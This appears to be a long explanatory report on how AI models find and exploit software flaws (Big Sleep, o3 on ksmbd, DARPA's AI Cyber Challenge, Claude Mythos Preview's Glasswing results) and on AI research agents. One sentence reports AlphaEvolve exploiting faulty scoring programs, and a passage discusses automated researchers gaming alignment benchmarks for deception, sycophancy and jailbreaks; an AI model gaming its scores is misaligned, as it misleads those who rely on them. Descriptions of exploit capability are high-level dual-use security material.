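Fuzzing automates the search for flaws by feeding a program random inputs, or slightly altered copies of valid ones, until something fails. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter those further. They also need a harness, a small program that passes each input to the part under test. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers on many open-source projects. But a fuzzer chooses inputs without any information about what the code is for. If a fault appears only when a four-byte field holds one exact value, a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion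 chance of triggering it.

Some faults also leave no visible trace. For example, a C program can write past the end of an array, overwrite whatever is stored next to it and keep running. Tools called sanitizers report illegal memory access as a program runs. AddressSanitizer, one of the best known, detects writes outside a block of memory and the use of memory the program has already released.

This makes a sanitizer a good verifier. Other people can reproduce its report by running the program on the input that triggered the fault, whether a person, a fuzzer or a language model proposed that input. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, think such reproducible crashes are a major reason fuzzing has spread further than static analysis, which flags suspicious code without running it. But a program may be unsafe even if a sanitizer reports nothing, and an attacker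 may not be able to exploit a fault that it does report.

### Letting the model test its guesses

In June 2024 Glazunov and Brand described Naptime, a system that let a language model work more like a human researcher. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis about a broken assumption. It writes an input to test the hypothesis, runs the program in a debugger, observes the result and tries again. When the model reports success, the system automatically checks that the program crashes.

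They tried Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta made of small artificial programs with planted flaws. Under the benchmark's original instructions, the model had to give an input that would crash the program immediately, without reasoning first. On one set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 out of 1 under those instructions and 1.00 with Naptime, with 20 attempts in each case. The model was the same, so the gain came from letting it reason and test its guesses.

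On another set of tasks, some of the successes were spurious. Many of the programs contained an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition the programmer relies on is false. Almost any unexpected character would trigger the assertion, and the benchmark counted that as a crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed the assertion, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. They also warned that a benchmark program always contains a flaw, whereas much of the work on real software is deciding where to look.

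### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Naptime developed into Big Sleep, an agent that Project Zero built with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) announced in November that Big Sleep, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an unreported memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine.

The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code as a starting point and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. Security researchers call this variant analysis, and they use it because where there was one bug, there is probably a similar one nearby. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, called it a key insight that language models are well suited to this kind of search.

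SQLite refers to a table's columns by number and uses −1 as a special value for the row's own identifier. One function didn't handle −1 separately. It subtracted 1 and used the result, −2, as a position in an array, so it wrote to memory before the array's start.

The agent found this flaw indirectly. Its first test failed because it needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite lacked, so the agent looked for another extension to use. While pursuing a vague idea about mishandled search conditions, it crashed the program through a slightly different fault, which was only loosely related to the code change it had started from. It then worked out the exact cause and wrote a short query that triggered the crash.

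An assertion in SQLite's own code stopped the program just before the illegal write. Released versions leave out such assertions. The team found that without this one, the write corrupted a pointer, which an attacker could probably have exploited. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in October, on the day they received the report and before any official release contained it.

Fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because of how people had set up the fuzzers. The OSS-Fuzz harness left out the extension that contains the faulty function, and another harness used an older version of the function without the fault. The Big Sleep team then ran a fuzzer, AFL, on a program that contained the flaw, with starting inputs that included the necessary keywords. It found nothing in 150 CPU-hours, which is some evidence that the flaw was hard to reach at random. But AFL is poorly suited to database queries,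 and the team thought that a fuzzer built for this target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

ITPro notes that Google's claim to a first covers only memory-safety flaws, because other AI tools had already found flaws of different types. In August 2024, for example, a system built by Team Atlanta found a null-pointer dereference in SQLite, an error in which the program tries to use an address that points to nothing. This inspired Google's team to test Big Sleep on the same software.

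### Heelan's hundred runs

Six months later Sean Heelan, a security researcher, found a flaw in the Linux kernel using OpenAI's o3 without an agent. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) explains that he had been reviewing ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found one flaw by hand, CVE-2025-37778, and used it to test the model.

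It is a use-after-free flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. By then the memory may contain something else, possibly data an attacker chose. Heelan gave each model the relevant code 100 times and asked it to look for flaws of this type, and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | about 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
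| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| o3 | about 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| o3 | about 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

On the shorter code, o3 wrongly reported no flaw in 66 runs, and Heelan counted 28 false alarms. With the 8 hits, the total is 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.

While reading the output for the longer code, Heelan found a report of a flaw he hadn't known about, now CVE-2025-37899. Two connections to the server can share one session. If one of them logs off, the kernel frees the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. To notice this, a reader has to consider what two parts of the program are doing at once. Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding such a flaw.

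In this experiment o3 could only read code and couldn't run the kernel under a sanitizer, so Heelan had to judge the reports himself. He put the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. He pointed out that if reports could be verified automatically, it wouldn't matter if 99% of them were nonsense.

The new report also showed that the repair he had proposed for the first flaw was inadequate. He had suggested clearing the pointer to the user record immediately after releasing the memory, which leaves a brief moment in which another connection can still use the pointer. Some of o3's earlier reports had included the same repair, but others had described the problem with it.

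A reader commented on Heelan's post that the discovery was unsurprising because the new flaw was so similar to the one he was testing with. Both flaws do involve the same user record, and Heelan had told o3 what type of flaw to look for. But he had missed the new flaw while studying this code himself.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised a much larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, seven teams' systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs written in C and Java. The systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final, and DARPA (2024) gives those of the semifinal.

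| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first said the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so older accounts report lower percentages.

These systems combined language models with fuzzers, which makes it harder to tell what the models contributed. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 planted flaws for up to six hours at a time, and it found 34. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models, because one team added only model-written inputs to basic fuzzing and still found several of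 the 22. Reaching some of these flaws required input in a strict file format or valid compressed data, which random changes rarely produce. For 15 of the 22, though, the task was to examine a particular recent change to the code, which indicated roughly where to look.

Repairs are harder to verify than flaws, because one crash proves that a flaw exists, but a program that no longer crashes on the same input may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write patches for the planted flaws. Human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches that had passed every automatic check. One patch from the experiments stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

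DARPA's announcement puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task. According to Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, this is the cost of one successful submission, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle linking these. One flaw could account for several submissions, so $152 is not the average cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws in DARPA's count, excluding the engineers' time.

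The teams found the 18 real flaws as a by-product of the competition. Six were in C programs and 12 in Java, and the teams supplied patches for 11, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Sanitizers identified two of the 25 as buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for some data. Most of the Java flaws make a program run out of memory or stack space, which usually lets an attacker crash it but not control it. DARPA then paid the finalists to search other important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Searches with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that year were on a much larger scale.

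### What makes a flaw new

The organisers had planted the flaws themselves, so they could tell that the finalists had missed nine of them. The flaws were also newly made, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. But finding a planted flaw isn't a discovery, since someone put it there. The organisers modelled most of the flaws on past ones, and a few were backdoors marked with the word "flag" that could be fixed just by deleting them.

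A known flaw in real software makes a more realistic test, but a model may have already read about the flaw or its fix. Testers can also give away part of the answer by choosing which code to supply. Heelan included exactly as many layers of function calls as the model needed to see the flaw, which he could do only because he already knew about it.

Finding an unreported flaw is stronger evidence of discovery than finding a known one, because the model has no published description to recall. But nobody knows how many other flaws the system missed, so we can't infer from Big Sleep's success what share of SQLite's remaining flaws it could find.

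A flaw can be called a "zero-day" even if other people already know about it. An attacker may have been using it in secret, or another researcher may be about to report it. The developers of one program in the DARPA final found and fixed a real flaw in parallel with the competition. The organisers had also included a few real zero-days among the planted flaws, so the competing systems weren't the first to find those.

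A new flaw can still follow a familiar pattern. Programmers have long made mistakes with special values like SQLite's −1, and the flaw o3 discovered closely resembled the one Heelan had found by hand. This would make a mathematical result less interesting, as it did for the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved by modifying an earlier proof, but it matters less in security. Google Project Zero chose variant analysis because attackers keep exploiting variants of flaws that developers have already fixed. A flaw's importance depends mainly on how many people use the software and what an attacker could do with the flaw, so an unoriginal mistake in the Linux kernel can do as much damage as an original one.

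## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for flaws on a large scale

In 2026 Anthropic's models began to report thousands of possible software flaws, faster than people could check or repair them. Some reports were mistaken, some described flaws that others had already found, and many described real flaws that no attacker could use. The number of reports is therefore not very informative until people have reviewed them.

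### Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tested it on open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model had Python, debuggers and fuzzers, but no specific instructions on how to look for flaws. The model found more than 500 previously unreported flaws, and people validated each one. TechRadar quotes Anthropic describing all of them as high-severity, and reports that some had gone unnoticed for decades in projects that fuzzers had tested for years.

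Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser is easier to assess because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the results. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. It found the first in about 20 minutes. According to The Hacker News (2026), this was a use-after-free flaw in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript.

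Those 22 vulnerabilities came from 112 reports. All 112 described real faults, and Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). But only a fifth of the reports led to a recognised vulnerability. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 high in severity, seven moderate and one low.

Fourteen is still a large number for such a heavily tested program, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. The perfect record on the 112 reports is less surprising, because Mozilla advised Anthropic on which findings were worth submitting.

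### How Mythos Preview searched

Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It didn't release the model to the public because it feared attackers would use it. Instead, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how Anthropic ran the search on each open-source project.

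1. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.
2. Many agents start work, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated. Each agent runs in an isolated environment with the program and its source code, and gets a one-paragraph prompt that asks it to find a vulnerability.
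3. The agent tests its guesses by running the program, as Google's Naptime did in 2024. It finishes by reporting either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a way to reproduce it.
4. Another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and interesting. This removes faults that would affect hardly anyone.
5. Security professionals check the most serious findings before Anthropic sends them to the project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code.

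The first two steps let Anthropic search a whole project without a person choosing where to look. Google's team had made that choice for Big Sleep by giving it recent changes to SQLite.

Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them automatically. Their results therefore provide less evidence about flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a faulty check of who may read a file.

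Anthropic also compared models on about 7,000 entry points, places where outside data enters a program, in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. Each model ran once per entry point, and Anthropic graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused one crash at level 3 and none above it. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets. This is good evidence that the model itself had improved, although Anthropic both ran and graded the test.

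### Two old flaws

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It came from two mistakes in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to confirm which data has arrived. The code didn't check that a number was within range, and it allowed an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it and the result changes sign. Together, these mistakes let an attacker crash the machine remotely by making it write to an address that pointed to nothing.

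The missing check was usually harmless, and the code that caused the crash seemed impossible to reach. To find the flaw, a reader had to notice that the missing check made that code reachable.

The search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this price makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

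The other flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. It used one number as a special value meaning "none", but an unusual file could make the same number appear as an ordinary value. FFmpeg would then write outside the memory set aside for the data. The SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found also involved a special value that the code mishandled.

The mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003, and a rewrite turned it into a vulnerability in 2010. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed it for the next 16 years. A flaw can go unnoticed that long without being especially dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues don't consider this one critical because they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

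### How many candidates were real and serious

A severity rating estimates the harm a flaw could cause, from low to critical. In April, Anthropic had contractors review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. They gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Based on these results, Anthropic expected the model's remaining findings to include more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

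A much larger sample was available six weeks later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Judged to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

The assessors, mostly from six outside security firms, judged 91% of the flaws they examined to be real, but only 62% to be both real and of high or critical severity. About 31% of the real flaws were rated below high. This result is weaker than the 89% exact agreement in April suggested, though the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

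Anthropic applied the 62% to all 6,202 and estimated that the search had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The estimate assumes that the unexamined flaws were similar to the examined ones. If the reviewers began with the most serious or convincing reports, the true number could be lower.

These figures also leave out flaws that Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found in their own software. Together, the partners reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check most of these totals because companies keep the details private while they fix the flaws.

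One confirmed flaw with a high rating was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site could have looked genuine. The library's developers have fixed it.

### How many reached maintainers and how many were repaired

A confirmed flaw still endangers users. The software's maintainers have to learn about it, write a patch (a code change that removes it), and release the new version. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded Anthropic's totals on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for 2 November, which cover all of its Claude models.

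| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But 629 is less than 2% of the nearly 38,000 candidates, so reporting them all as flaws would be very misleading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash Claude produced or vulnerability it suspected, before anyone has reviewed it.

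By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic calls this a true positive rate of 94.2%. This generous definition includes flaws that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable.

The 94.2% figure also doesn't cover most of the reports maintainers received. The outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent maintainers the other 3,225 without that check, often because they had asked for everything it had.

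According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in October Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 unverified reports sent directly to maintainers. The total fell in November, after Anthropic discovered that many of its findings duplicated one another and stopped counting the duplicates.

To let outsiders check its claims later, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a tiny change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that Anthropic had written down the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the finding is correct or that nobody else knew about the flaw.

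Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has used this public ledger to criticise the programme. His *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in November. The dashboard's figure of 629 patches is probably the better estimate of repairs, since the ledger withholds many details until after the disclosure period.

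Garrity also traced 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. The small share counts against the idea that one company's models now find most software flaws. The small number of attacks is weaker evidence against the programme, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone attacks them.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days before the details become public, they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many of them already have too much work. Patching a flaw of high or critical severity took two weeks on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

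The 90-day period can't explain the November figure, because maintainers had received 1,596 reports by May, more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, most of those reports would still have no known patch. As with OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, models were producing results faster than people could deal with them.

### What maintainers found

Mozilla's experience is the best outside evidence of Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, compared with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Mozilla knows its own code and wouldn't normally spend time repairing harmless oddities. However, Anthropic's account doesn't give the severity of the 271 or how much computing each search used.

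The public records also include flaws in the Linux kernel, the database PostgreSQL and the encryption library OpenSSL. Both Linux flaws are use-after-free flaws and are rated high severity because an ordinary user could exploit them to gain control of the computer.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, had a very different experience from Mozilla's. Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and it runs on billions of devices. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to examine curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the team called the remaining one "just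 a bug".

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those tools had gone first, when curl had more bugs and they were easier to find. His conclusion was also based on a single scan of one unusually well-tested program.

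The curl team had a larger sample in November, after joining OSS Scanner. Anthropic had launched the service in October to let maintainers request scans and review the results themselves. It doesn't say exactly which model the service uses. The service's first report on curl listed 45 vulnerabilities, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| The curl team's verdict | Number |
|---|---|
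| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the facts backwards, and its proposed repair would have introduced the weakness it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described real problems. This is close to Anthropic's true positive rate, yet only 11% of the findings were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. The Firefox results show a similar gap between real faults and security flaws. Part of the gap in curl exists because the team had recently become stricter about what deserves even a low rating. Two competent reviewers can agree on all the facts about a flaw and still disagree about whether it counts as a vulnerability.

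Stenberg is much more positive about AI tools in general. He thinks they are far better at finding security flaws than earlier code analysers, partly because they can detect when code doesn't do what a comment next to it describes. By November 2026, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, many of them reported by researchers who used AI.

The reports have also become a burden. In May the team received more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Stenberg had to check each claim, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and explain it to users. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about how much he was working.

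### AISLE's objection

AISLE is a security company whose AI tool had examined curl before Mythos Preview did. It claims that small open models, which anybody can download and run, can recognise some of the same flaws when given the relevant code. If that is right, understanding these flaws doesn't require a restricted model from a leading laboratory.

But choosing the code for a model removes most of the search. A passage of 100 lines is less than 0.1% of curl's code. In Sean Heelan's test, o3 found the known Linux flaw much less often when he supplied more of the surrounding code.

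False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a project has 2,000 passages of code and five contain a flaw. A model that recognises 80% of flawed passages and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will report four real flaws and about 200 false alarms. A test that uses only the flawed passages will measure the 80% but not the false alarms. A fairer test would also include sound code, such as the repaired version of each passage, and count how often the model flags it.

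AISLE's claim still matters, because a good search system can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. Anthropic's agents each focus on one file, so they don't have to understand the whole project at once. Someone could run a small model on every file in the same way, and a sanitizer could automatically discard most of the false alarms about memory errors. But the small model would have to write an input that triggers each flaw, which is harder than pointing out suspicious code.

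Anthropic's comparison of its own models on 7,000 entry points suggests that a better model helps a lot when the task includes producing the crash. The most plausible reading of both results is that many models can now explain a flaw once they see it, but fewer can search a large program for flaws and prove they are real. AISLE and Anthropic both sell AI security tools, so each has a commercial interest in this argument. An independent test that gave several models the same projects, search system and budget could settle much of the argument.

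### OpenAI's Critical level

The results so far come from companies that described their models' abilities after observing them, but OpenAI had set a standard in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical systems. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

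The condition on zero-days is demanding because a model must both find a flaw and exploit it. Opus 4.6 could find flaws in Firefox, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working attacks only twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Both models were working with flaws that Mozilla had already repaired, so the experiment measured only the ability to write an attack. Mythos Preview found one flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate, but couldn't produce a working attack for it.

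OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September 2026. The evidence OpenAI published includes Astra's attacks on vulnerabilities from the previous three months and on two zero-days.

Astra's score of 39.0% on the recent vulnerabilities shows that it can attack flaws that people or other systems had already found. The two zero-days are closer to what the framework describes, because Astra both found and exploited them. But two cases wouldn't establish that it can find and exploit flaws at every severity level and in many well-protected systems.

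The framework also doesn't say how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to use its judgement. A careful company should apply a label like Critical before the evidence is complete, since waiting for certainty could mean releasing a dangerous model without enough protection. The Critical level is therefore a sensible trigger for safeguards, but a less exact measure of what Astra can discover.

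## New research outside mathematics: papers, hypotheses and an enzyme system

Lean can confirm a proof and a crash can confirm a software flaw, but no program can confirm that a paper deserves publication or that a biologist is right about what a gene does. Scientists rely on slower checks, such as peer review, in which other experts read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They also run experiments to test whether a claim holds, and a second group may repeat them. Over the years, other researchers build on the result or ignore it, which shows what they think of it.

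### A generated paper passes peer review

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted papers written by its own AI system to peer review. The system's first version, from 2024, needed people to write a code template for each topic and often produced short-sighted experiments. The second version needs only a broad topic, from which it proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results as a paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes the system's experimentation as a tree search. The system tries several versions of a program, uses the best one as the starting point for new variations, and repeats this at each stage of the project.

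Sakana's staff picked three of the generated papers and submitted them to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which was high enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper before publication, as planned.

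That paper tested a penalty that was supposed to help a neural network handle new combinations of things it had learned separately. The penalty didn't help, but the workshop had asked for reports of failures like this.

Workshops are for early or minor work. According to Sakana, they typically accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% at the main conferences. At 65%, about two out of three ordinary papers would get in, and one of Sakana's three did. Its own researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, and they found errors such as crediting a well-known type of network to the wrong author. The experiment shows that an AI system can write something reviewers accept as a normal workshop paper. It is much weaker evidence that the paper contributed anything, since reviewers don't usually rerun the experiments they read about.

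Even review at a main conference is an unreliable test. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of those that the other accepted, so someone who submits enough generated papers will eventually get one accepted.

### Research questions set by other people

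Sakana's system also had the advantage of choosing its own question, so it could pick one it could handle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead gave an agent the central question of a high-quality paper that hadn't been published yet. The researchers who wrote that paper then graded the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, and they used it in place of blind peer review, which they consider overstretched and partly random.

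Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

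This is a better test of research than the workshop, because the graders had spent a long time on the same question as the agent. But it covered only two papers, and the graders may have undervalued approaches that differed from their own. Stronger models have also appeared since July. The gap between engineering and research is still informative. An agent can check whether its code runs, but it can't see from the output that a working experiment fails to answer the question.

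### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Agents do better when there is already a way to measure success numerically. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme for researchers, looks at ten ways language models misbehave, all of which public benchmarks already measure. They include deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The automated researchers had to propose training methods and data that would improve a model's scores on several benchmarks at once without making it much less capable.

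The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. A method could score well by exploiting the benchmarks, as AlphaEvolve exploited faulty scoring programs, so *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports further tests. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the automated researchers hadn't used, to audits of a model's behaviour over a long conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

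Between them, 28 experienced researchers worked on seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their methods did worse than the best automated ones, but the conditions were too different for a direct comparison. The people had only one attempt, whereas the automated researchers could work towards better scores, and only the best automated methods were included. Eight hours is also very little time for a research project. In another experiment, starting from the people's ideas didn't improve the automated researchers' results. For problems like these, the ability to try many things may matter more than a good first idea.

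Most alignment research doesn't come with such a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this research involves many fuzzy tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated work on them could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a company might then be confident that a dangerous model was safe.

### A hypothesis that a laboratory had already confirmed

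In biology, an experiment can show that a hypothesis is right even if reviewers doubt it. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, produces hypotheses for scientists to test. It uses several agents to propose ideas, criticise them and rank them against one another.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his group had already answered but not published. The question involves phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some parasitic pieces of DNA inside bacteria can make their own heads but no tails, yet nearly identical copies turn up in different bacterial species. Penadés's group had found that the heads join with tails from different phages. The tail determines which species the resulting particle can enter.

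The co-scientist returned five hypotheses within two days, and the one it ranked first matched the group's finding. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

The model can't have read the unpublished result, but the group's earlier papers contained much of the answer. The title of one from 2023 says that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread, and the co-scientist had that paper to work with. It still had to work out that the tails could come from phages that infect other species.

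The researchers had been slow to take this step because they assumed that heads and tails join only inside an infected cell, where the available tails would normally suit that cell's species. They later discovered that cells also release tailless heads, which can pick up tails outside the cell. The co-scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it did not account for the supposed restriction that had misled the experts. Penadés has said that all the pieces were already in print and that the system put them together. That is useful, but it is a smaller achievement than rediscovering years of work in two days, because much of the researchers' time went into the experiments that showed the idea was true.

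### An enzyme system in giant phages

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company's new biology group had asked Claude to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed those to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Then it wrote a report for Anthropic's scientists.

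The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs mainly in phages with very large genomes. It has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why ordinary software could have missed this. Programs that search such databases sort sequences by features people specified in advance, so they overlook oddities nobody thought to specify. Experts can spot these by eye, but not in billions of sequences. The researchers say the agents' transcripts show that Claude found ART by reading the DNA directly.

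The laboratory evidence is much narrower than the comparison with CRISPR suggests. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two tests. Anthropic's scientists first reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA made while a phage infected bacteria. They found that the repeats had produced many small RNA molecules. They then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and found small RNAs again.

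So the repeats are active, but nobody has shown that the enzyme works, that it uses these RNAs, or that the system edits genes. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own press release. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

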